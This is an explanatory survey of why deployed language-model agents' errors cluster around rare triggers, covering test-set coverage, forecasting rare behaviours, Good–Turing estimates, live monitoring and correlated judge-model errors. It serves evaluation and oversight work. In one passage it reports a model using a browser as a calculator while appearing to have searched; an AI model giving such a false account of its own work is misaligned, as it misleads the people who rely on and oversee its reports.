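In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists conflicting instructions among 15 ways such systems fail, and warns that engineers often blame an unreliable model instead. That is plausible, since the errors would look random to anyone who hadn't noticed the expired cards. But Vinay gives no counts or experiments, so this cause has weaker support than the others. Removing instructions one at a time, as Anthropic's engineers did in 2026, would reveal the conflict only if the test conversations included an expired card.

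### Phrasings and languages the agent handles worse

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task without changing its meaning could noticeably lower some models' accuracy. Switching languages is a more drastic rewording. It can affect the search as well as the model, for example if a customer writes in Spanish and the help pages are only in English.

In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The test had 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and scored the answers out of 24. The average was high, at 23.15, but for 14 of the questions the score depended on the language. For five of them, the gap between the best and worst language was at least three points, and the largest gap was nine.

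Such gaps barely change the average because a nine-point loss on one answer lowers the mean of 81 answers by only 0.11. The same underlying model answered in all three languages, so differences between models can't explain the gaps. But chance might explain some of them, because Meng scored only one answer to each question in each language.

### Tools and account states that take a rare path

Some triggers are unusual states of the account or conversation, regardless of the customer's wording. The agent may handle the usual kind of order well but fail in one of these states.

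Jiang and colleagues describe one such conversation from Keeta's food-delivery service. A customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and told the agent that it was looking at the wrong order. The agent's rules required it to ask for the right one and discard what it had found. Instead, it kept the old order and showed it again. The conversation ended with a transfer to a member of staff before anyone had checked the order the customer meant. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but it is clear enough that the trigger was a correction made after the agent had already looked something up. A test in which every simulated customer picks the right order first time would never include this trigger.

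*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) gives a fuller account of faults in the software around a model, based on 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent over eight weeks. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error message where the model expected news, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, the software read the model's output by counting lines, although the model occasionally left one out.

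Wei Wu separates each incident into the event that set it off, the design flaw that spread it and whatever kept it hidden. The review also covers why the failure happened when it did, including any individually harmless conditions that had coincided for the first time. The retailer might find that its order system returns an error only when an order ships from two warehouses and one parcel has already arrived. A model that reads the error message might then tell the customer that everything is on its way.

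### When many customers ask the same thing

Errors can also cluster when many customers ask the same question at around the same time. After a price change or an outage, thousands may ask it within hours, and even a small weakness in how the agent handles it then produces a burst of similar errors.

Suppose the retailer's agent errs on 4% of questions about late parcels and on 1% of everything else. On an ordinary day it gets 50 late-parcel questions. Then a snowstorm closes a depot, and 5,000 more customers ask where their parcels are.

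| | Ordinary day | Day of the snowstorm |
|---|---|---|
| Late-parcel questions | 50 | 5,050 |
| Errors on them, at 4% | 2 | 202 |
| Other conversations | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Errors on them, at 1% | about 100 | about 100 |
| Overall error rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The overall error rate has doubled, and most of the errors now concern late parcels, but the agent is no worse than before, because its p(x) has not changed for any question. If the retailer recalculated the rate with the ordinary day's mix of questions, it would still get 1.0%.

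Bishop saw a related effect in the reactor programs. Real sensor readings change little from one moment to the next, so Bishop fed the programs inputs that moved in small random steps. The average failure rate was about the same as with unrelated inputs, but the failures were no longer evenly spaced. Just after a failure, the inputs were still close to the failure region and the program was likely to fail again, while after a long run without failures they had usually moved away from it. Bishop adds that if normal inputs lie near the edge of a failure region, a slight shift in them can change the failure rate greatly.

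Demand and the agent's error rate can also rise together. When the retailer raises its delivery charge, the old page becomes wrong and more people ask about the charge. If 20 people a day used to ask and the agent always answered correctly, it made no errors. If 500 ask on the first day and the agent quotes the old charge to 80% of them, it makes 400 errors that day. The number of errors is the number of questions multiplied by the error rate, and the new charge increases both. Cursor's login fault may have had a similar effect.

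The distinction affects which repair makes sense. After the price change, the retailer has to correct the page. During the snowstorm, it could write and check one answer about late parcels for everyone, which would hardly be worth the trouble if only 50 people a day asked. It is unclear how often such bursts cause errors. ACCU's blog describes the effect of users' inputs on reported faults as important but rarely researched, even for ordinary software.

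### Whether a few causes explain most errors

If Adams's finding also held for AI agents, a company could remove most of its agents' errors by correcting a few faults. Published counts seem at first to support this.

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) examines the 100 samples with the lowest satisfaction scores from a customer-service chatbot. GPT-5 diagnosed what had gone wrong in each, the researchers grouped the diagnoses by meaning, and a PhD student checked the groups. All the diagnoses fell into four categories. In the largest, with 44%, the chatbot failed to grasp key information or what the user wanted. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, reports a similar pattern for the best agent tested, which failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the failures involving a database, 60% had the wrong record or value, and in another 28% the agent never made the required change.

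But these categories describe errors, not the faults that caused them. A wrong value in a database could come from an outdated page, a misread date or a broken tool, and each needs a different repair. An engineer can't tell from "Failed to grasp key information" what to correct. The researchers also built the four categories from the diagnoses, so it is unsurprising that the categories cover all of them.

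Wei Wu traced each of the 22 incidents further back and sorted them into five classes, the largest of which has eight incidents. The faults within a class were in different places, and new ones kept appearing in new forms after earlier ones had been repaired, so a large class doesn't mean that the faults were concentrated. The classes are also open to doubt, because Wu and an AI assistant, who run the system together, did all the sorting with no independent check and revised the classes whenever two incidents in a row didn't fit.

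Better data exist for the servers that run language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports that people used a written rulebook to classify 156 serious incidents into four causes. Their agreement was about 0.89, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the four labels consistently, but there could still be more than four things to repair. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the primary cause of the incidents it studied at Microsoft. Both studies cover breakdowns in a service, not wrong answers from one that is running normally.

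A more basic objection is that random errors look clustered to anyone who sorts them afterwards. If we divide agent A's traffic into 100 question types of equal size, its random errors average about one per type each day. By chance alone, about 37 types will have no errors that day, a few will have three or more, and the worst 20 will contain about half of the total. There is roughly an 85% chance that at least one type will have four or more, and an analyst who looks at that type will probably think of a reason for it.

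Even a careful measure of concentration can mislead when errors are few. Kim and colleagues measure how unevenly errors are spread over the possible values for a blank. The score is 0 when the spread is perfectly even and nearly 1 when all the errors fall on one of many values. They estimate one model's failure rate on one problem at 0.0254%, or about 25 failures in 100,000 versions. If a blank had 100 possible values, 25 failures scattered at random would score at least 0.75. Chance can't explain their most striking results, though, such as 82% of a model's failures falling on a single fraction.

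More data would help show whether the pattern is chance or has a real cause. Over 100 days, agent A's worst 20 types would contain only about 23% of its errors, against 20% if the errors were perfectly even. A faster test is to pick the worst 20 types on Monday and count their errors on Tuesday. Their share should fall from about half to about a fifth if Monday's pattern was chance, and stay high if it had a real cause. The categories have to be defined the same way on both days, and the analyst has to count correct conversations as well as errors.

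The most convincing test is to correct the suspected trigger and see whether errors fall. The retailer could correct its gift-card page for a random half of conversations and leave the old page in place for the rest. If the corrected half then has about 20 errors a day and the other half about 50, the page was causing about 30 errors a day in each half before the correction, or about 60% of agent C's total. Published error counts for customer-service agents rarely come with a test like this, so it remains unproven that a few causes explain most of these agents' errors.

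## Why tests before release miss triggers, and how rare ones can be forecast

Before releasing an agent, a company normally runs it on a set of test conversations. These can reveal a trigger only if at least one of them contains it, and whether a rare trigger appears in the set is largely luck.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose the company draws n tests at random from real traffic, and a share s of that traffic contains a given trigger. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − s, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − s)^n.

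| Trigger share | Absent from 200 tests | Absent from 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it | Occurrences per day in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | under 0.01% | about 300 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% | about 30,000 | 1 |

A set of 200 tests has a 13% chance of containing no gift-card question. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 times has a 90% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 tests, yet the retailer's customers run into it about once a day.

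Tests that include the trigger may still fail to reveal it. Agent C gets only 60% of gift-card questions wrong, so there is a 30% chance that 200 tests will show no gift-card error. The chance of two or more is only 34%, and a single error would look like another of the agent's scattered errors.

Repeating the same tests helps less than adding new ones. Running each of the 200 conversations five times lowers the 30% chance of missing the trigger to 14%. More repeats can't lower it below 13%, which is the chance that none of the 200 conversations involves a gift card. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different conversations lowers it to 0.2%. A company still needs some repeats to measure the intraclass correlation, so it has to divide its runs between repeats and new conversations.

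### What a clean set of tests proves

If the overall error rate is m, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − m)^n. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. So after n tests with no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For the retailer, a thousand tests with no errors give a limit of about 0.3%, which still allows up to 30 errors a day.

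The rule doesn't tell the retailer where those errors might be. They could be scattered over all its customers, or they could affect everyone who asks one particular question with a share of 0.3%. The tests say even less about any single slice. About ten of the 1,000 would concern gift cards, and ten successes in a row show only that the agent errs on fewer than 26% of such questions. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is too rough for so few tests.)

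The rule also assumes independent tests. If the design effect makes the 1,000 tests equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the limit rises from 0.3% to 6%.

Measuring a very low error rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. The retailer would need almost three years to receive that many conversations.

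### Forecasting from near misses

Marking each test right or wrong discards useful information. Two questions may both get correct answers even though the agent errs on one of them once in a million runs and on the other once in ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. Their method has five steps:

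1. Measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a wrong answer, this is the same as p(x).
2. Rank the queries by this probability to find its largest quantiles. The quantile Q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches. With 1,000 test queries, the highest probability is roughly Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is roughly Q(100).
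3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of many distributions.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

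Suppose the agent gets the riskiest of 1,000 test questions wrong once in 100 runs, and the tenth riskiest once in 1,000 runs. A line through these two points illustrates the arithmetic. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Here the base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2, so the factor is two-thirds.

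| Number of questions | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.89 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test set sizes they tried, including sets of only 100 queries, 72% were.

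They compared this with a simpler "log-normal" forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the top ten. The log-normal forecast did worse, which suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250), compared with 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for the straight line. It was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The difference was larger when they forecast what fraction of queries would exceed a given risk. There, the straight line was off by less than one order of magnitude on average, and the log-normal forecast by more than three.

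The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. If a forecast is one in a billion and should have been one in 20 million, the difference matters little to a retailer.

The number of answers to grade is a bigger obstacle. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. A wrong refund date can be worded in many ways, so the retailer would have to run each question repeatedly and grade every answer. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 or 500 runs per query, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Running 1,000 questions 100 times each would produce 100,000 answers to grade. The retailer would probably grade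 them with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's conversations. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of good answers, its mistakes would hide any error probability much below 1%.

The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and its results can change considerably depending on which ten queries rank highest. The models tested were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which newer models have long since replaced. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

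### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most relevant follow-up for triggers, splits the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The second comes from any bend in the supposedly straight line and can push the forecast either way. The third arises when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input, which makes the forecast too low.

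In one of their experiments, the risky kind made up 0.32% of inputs. A test set of 44 usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line described only the ordinary inputs. They also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

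Agent B is an extreme case because it errs only when a gift card is involved. If the test set has no gift-card questions, every score is as low as it can be and there is nothing to extrapolate. The forecast suits errors that become gradually more likely as questions get harder, and is much less suitable for a fault like the outdated page, which affects only one separate group of customers.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. Most companies that rent a model can't train it this way, and the training requires existing examples of the rare inputs.

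A test set with only one phrasing of each question may also miss the risky one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. But they also found that accurate estimates for one set of queries could predict both the average and the worst risk on new queries.

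In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn more generally about forecasting with straight lines. They forecast something different, how often a model will succeed at least once in many attempts. A line fitted to a few attempts can follow a pattern that fades as attempts increase, while the pattern that eventually replaces it is still too weak to see. They got better predictions by modelling how difficulty varies between problems and running the hardest ones more times.

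### Error types seen only once

A tester can also ask how many errors will be of a kind that hasn't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and colleagues apply to facts in training data, works for types of error too:

chance that the next conversation shows a new type of error ≈ number of error types seen exactly once ÷ number of conversations tested

To see why, we can set aside one tested conversation at random. It contains an error type absent from all the others only if that type occurred exactly once in the tests. The next conversation will be drawn in the same way, so the share of tested conversations with such an error type estimates the chance that the next one will contain a type not seen in testing.

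For example, suppose the retailer runs 2,000 random tests of agent C and finds 20 errors. Twelve concern gift cards, three concern delivery charges, two concern warranties, and the other three are each of a different type. Three types therefore appeared only once, so an estimated 3 in 2,000 conversations, or 0.15%, will have a type of error that the tests never showed. The retailer could expect about 15 such errors a day even if it removed every type it had found.

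*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing, borrowing it from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. In the paper's main example, a program generated random inputs for a piece of image-reading software, and each different path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million.

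No input had made the software crash, so any later crash would have to be on a new path. The chance of a new path was therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance of a crash. This limit applied only to inputs like those the testing program generated, which may differ from what users send.

Estimating how many species remain is harder than estimating the chance of meeting one. A standard formula divides the square of the number of species seen once by twice the number seen twice. After 12 hours of testing, 447 paths had been seen once and 70 twice, which gave an estimate of about 1,400 undiscovered paths. The remaining six and a half days of testing found only about 450 more. The testing program chose new inputs partly on the basis of earlier results, which the formula doesn't account for.

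The Good–Turing estimate is also uncertain when it depends on only three errors. Kalai and colleagues quote a general guarantee for it, but for 2,000 tests this means only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.15%. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though unseen types may remain.

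Testers who check the estimate after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good are likely to stop on a lucky batch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new error type is below some level, say 1%. While the true chance is higher, the bets are at best fair, so a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake grows that much, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 1%.

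They tried this on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. About 15% of the sessions contained a failure, and a language model helped sort the failures into 538 types, so most types must have been rare. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When they let a cheaper automatic grader do most of the labelling, they needed only about 900 reliable labels but nearly 9,000 sessions.

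The result depends heavily on what counts as a new type. If the retailer puts every wrong answer about money into one category, it will soon stop finding new types, even if a problem with expired gift cards remains undiscovered. As Li and colleagues point out, the limit also doesn't account for how much an error costs, so the rare type still to come could be the most expensive one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) suggests the stricter standard of estimating how much traffic falls in conditions that the tests covered fewer than some minimum number of times. This would suit agent C, because an agent that gets 40% of gift-card cases right can still pass a single test.

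### Random, stratified and deliberately varied test sets

What a test set can reveal depends on how the company chooses the conversations. A random sample reflects the mix of real traffic. A stratified sample takes a set number of conversations from each group, such as refunds and deliveries. Testers build a deliberately varied set by finding or writing unusual cases.

| Test set | Likely to catch | Cannot estimate well |
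|---|---|---|
| Random | Common triggers, including ones nobody has thought of | Error rates on rare inputs |
| Stratified | Triggers in the groups that get extra tests | Error rates on rare triggers that cut across the groups |
| Deliberately varied | Rare combinations that testers can imagine | How often customers will meet the errors |

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers took random conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They then forecast whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the random sample got the direction right in 12 of them, while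 forecasts from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right in seven, close to chance.

The random sample predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though it was usually closer when a rate changed a lot. Its worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers trace most of this error to differences between the test environment and the live one, not to changes in what users asked. A retailer could make the same mistake by testing its agent against an order system that always responds promptly.

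Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations probably won't show a failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as a stratified test set does.

For example, the retailer could test 500 gift-card questions and 500 others. If agent C answers 300 of the gift-card questions and two of the others wrong, the raw error rate is 30%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of real questions gives 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 1%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 random tests, and the retailer learns far more about gift cards.

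Stratifying can also help catch a trigger that nobody has identified, if it is in a group that gets extra tests. Expired gift cards come up in 2% of refund conversations, and refunds are 5% of traffic. A random set of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of including no conversations about expired gift cards. If 200 of the 1,000 tests are about refunds, that chance falls to 2%. But the extra refund tests leave fewer tests for other topics, such as delivery, so triggers there become easier to miss.

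Kim and colleagues automate the choice of which inputs to test more. Their method fills the blanks in a maths problem with random values, then favours values that appear in failures, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than purely random sampling for the same precision. It saved more runs when the errors were more concentrated. But it learns only from failures, so it keeps sampling at random if the early rounds contain none.

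In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of an answer. They take the prompts that produced the longest answers in a first sample, try similar prompts to find still longer answers, and repeat. This can split an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 into three steps of about 1 in 10 each, and as few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. The method would be harder to apply to refund dates, which are usually either right or wrong. The prompts are also artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

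Deliberately varied tests are the easiest way to reach combinations that a random sample would probably miss. The retailer's testers could write conversations in which a gift card has expired, a customer corrects the order number after the agent has looked it up, or a reply comes after an hour's pause, the condition that exposed the bug in Claude Code. If the agent fails 30 of 100 such tests, the testers can't infer its overall error rate, because they didn't choose the tests in proportion to traffic. But once a test has revealed a trigger, the retailer can search past conversations to find out how common it is and estimate how many customers it would affect.

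No test set can include a trigger that doesn't exist yet. If the retailer raises its delivery charge a month after release and forgets to update the page, the agent will start giving wrong answers to a question it got right in every test.

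## How errors are recognised in live conversations

If the retailer raises its delivery charge and forgets to update the help page, only live conversations can reveal the mistake. But live conversations don't come with the right answers to check against, and those answers are often late, costly or impossible to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main obstacles to monitoring. The report, written for the American standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

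A company therefore has to rely on signs that a conversation went wrong:

| Sign | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarms | Timeouts, crashes and rejected tool calls | Wrong answers from software that is running normally | Very low |
| Checks of the final account state | Wrong or missing refunds and bookings | Wrong information that changes nothing in the account | Low, once someone has written the rules |
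| Ratings and complaints | Errors that customers notice | Errors they don't notice, and customers who don't respond | Low |
| Repeat contacts | Errors that come to light later | Customers who give up | Low, but the sign comes days or weeks late |
| Requests for a person | Conversations that are visibly going badly | Wrong answers that sound right | Low |
| Human review | Most kinds of error, if the reviewer knows the right rule | Everything outside the sample | High |
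| Judge models | Errors that show in the transcript or tool results, in all traffic | Errors the judge would also make | Moderate |

The hardest errors to find are *silent errors*, which trigger no technical alarm and leave conversations that look complete. When the agent wrongly tells the woman with the kettle that all her money will go back to her bank card, the software is working normally. She has no reason to complain or ask for a person, and she may well give the conversation five stars. The first sign might come two weeks later, when she writes again because part of the money is missing.

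Checking the final account state is better at catching wrong actions than wrong explanations. If the refund tool splits the money correctly but the agent explains the split wrongly, the account will show no error. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that benchmarks such as τ-bench already assess the state in which an agent leaves the system. Benchmark designers know what that state should be, but in live use a retailer can only check general rules, for example that no refund exceeds the original payment, or that a refund exists whenever the agent says it has issued one. Huo and colleagues add that many failures are visible only in the agent's recorded steps, so it makes sense to store tool calls and their results along with the dialogue.

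Survey results depend on which customers respond. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Repeat contacts avoid that problem, but customers also come back for other reasons. Suppose 10% of the retailer's customers normally write again within two weeks, and half of those who got a wrong answer do. Agent C's 60 gift-card errors a day would then add 24 repeat contacts to the usual 1,000, too few to notice. The increase is easier to see among gift-card customers alone, where repeat contacts rise from 10 to 34.

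Human review is the closest thing to an answer key, but it is slow. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation can check about 100 in a working day. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer will find one error a day on average, and will see only one conversation about a gift card. The reviewer also needs to know the right rule, because someone who looks it up on the outdated help page will approve the wrong answer.

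### Why a high closure rate can hide errors

Many companies track the share of conversations that close without help from staff. An agent can raise this figure by answering questions it should have handed over. Suppose agent B closes 7,000 of its 10,000 daily conversations, including all 100 about gift cards, which are the only ones it gets wrong. If it passed those 100 customers to staff instead, its closure rate would fall from 70% to 69% and it would make no errors.

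Conversations that customers abandon in frustration also count as closed. A rising closure rate can therefore mean that the agent has improved, that it has become overconfident, or that more customers are giving up. A company can find out which by reviewing a random sample of closed conversations.

### Loud and quiet tool failures

The agent reads every tool result, so it might notice a fault before anyone else. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested this with 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including travel booking, share trading and a ticketing desk. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault partway through each task.

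Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning that the agent got an explicit error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth kind was quiet, meaning that the call succeeded but returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A fifth group of trials had no fault. Six models made 1,920 attempts, and excluding those in which the agent never called the faulty tool left 1,694 to analyse.

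| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although they called for different responses. The error message evidently made the difference. Asking two of the models to check every result briefly didn't help.

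For using the agent's reactions as an alarm, the rate at which it reacts to right tool results (26.8%) matters as much as the rate at which it reacts to wrong ones (58.8%). If 1% of a live agent's 10,000 tool results were quietly wrong, it would react to about 59 of the 100 wrong results and about 2,650 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 2% of its reactions would point to a real fault.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). The reasoning models were on average 9.3 percentage points less likely to notice a fault, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after one. Both kinds of model reached the right final state about equally often. The gap in noticing was clear only for Qwen3, and three pairs of older or smaller models are weak evidence about today's best models.

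Quiet faults barely affected the final state. Runs with a quiet fault ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. However, comparing final states misses some errors, because an agent can read a wrong value and repeat it to the customer without changing the account.

Kraishan used a language model to decide from the agent's words whether it had noticed a fault. The model's labels matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it, so the true rates of noticing may be higher. Kraishan recommends checking values as they reach the agent. The retailer could do this with a few lines of code that reject any refund larger than the order total.

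### When the measure itself is broken

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the retailer counts complaints with a script that searches its customer database for a label, and a software update renames the label. The script would then find no complaints, and staff could mistake the fault for an unusually good day.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measure as blind to a kind of failure if it gives the same values as it would for a working system and no other signal reveals the failure. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if a suitable check is possible but nobody has set it up, and structural if no use of the available signals could reveal the failure. Blindness caused by not counting repeat contacts would be incidental. If the agent, the judge and the reviewers all depend on the outdated help page, and customers never come back, the blindness is structural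 until someone gets the new rule from another source.

Bajaj's clearest example is a training bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library. The bug distorted the calculations that update a model, but the usual charts of training progress looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification.

Bajaj also classified 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that 53% were silent. This figure doesn't show how often failures are silent in general, because one author chose and classified the cases, and undiscovered failures couldn't be included.

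A company can test its monitor the same way it tests its agent. The retailer could add ten conversations with known errors to the judge's queue every day. If the judge usually flags eight of them and one day flags none, the monitor needs repair.

### Why a judge can miss the clustered errors

A judge model can read all 10,000 conversations a day, which is more than any affordable team of reviewers could read. The more often the judge fails on the same inputs as the agent, the more errors it misses.

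Write q(x) for the chance that the judge would pass a wrong answer to input x. If the two fail independently once the input is fixed, the chance that both fail on it is p(x) × q(x). Averaged over the traffic, this gives:

chance that both fail = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is the average of p(x) × q(x) minus the average of p(x) times the average of q(x). It is positive when inputs that are harder for the agent also tend to be harder for the judge.

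The idea that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others goes back to *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. For each input, Eckhardt and Lee considered the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail. If two versions come from randomly chosen programmers, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of the squared share across inputs. This equals the square of the average share plus the variance of the share. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so when difficulty varies, even teams that have never met will tend to fail on the same inputs.

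The intraclass correlation uses the same kind of variance. A judge with exactly the same failure probabilities as agent C would miss about 36% of agent C's errors, the same share that would recur if the agent ran again.

A judge that shares the agent's documents can do much worse. Suppose it relies on the same outdated help page as the agent, and so passes every wrong answer about gift cards and 10% of wrong answers about everything else. Its average q, the chance that it passes a wrong answer, is then 10.9%.

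| | Errors per day | Missed if failures were independent | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent B | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Agent C | 100 | 11 | 64 |

The covariance is zero for agent A because its p(x) is the same for every x. The judge finds no errors for agent B and 36 for agent C, all of them scattered, with no common cause to repair.

With agent C, the retailer might still find the old page by luck. A judge that relies on that page will also fail the 40 correct answers about gift cards, so gift cards will stand out among its flags. Anyone who reads a few of those conversations should then discover the old page. With agent B, the judge and the agent always agree about gift cards, so the judge won't flag any of those answers for someone to read.

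Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. The covariance can then be negative, so that two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The retailer's judge should therefore have different information from the agent. It could get the gift-card rule directly from the finance department, along with the payment record and the full list of tool calls.

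### How alike different models' errors are

Using another company's model as the judge is a less reliable way to get independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may have occurred because one wrong option was more tempting than the others.

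When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers as wrong when it would have answered differently.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its family as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

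Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges each err on 8% of cases, a correlation of 0.56 means that both err on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

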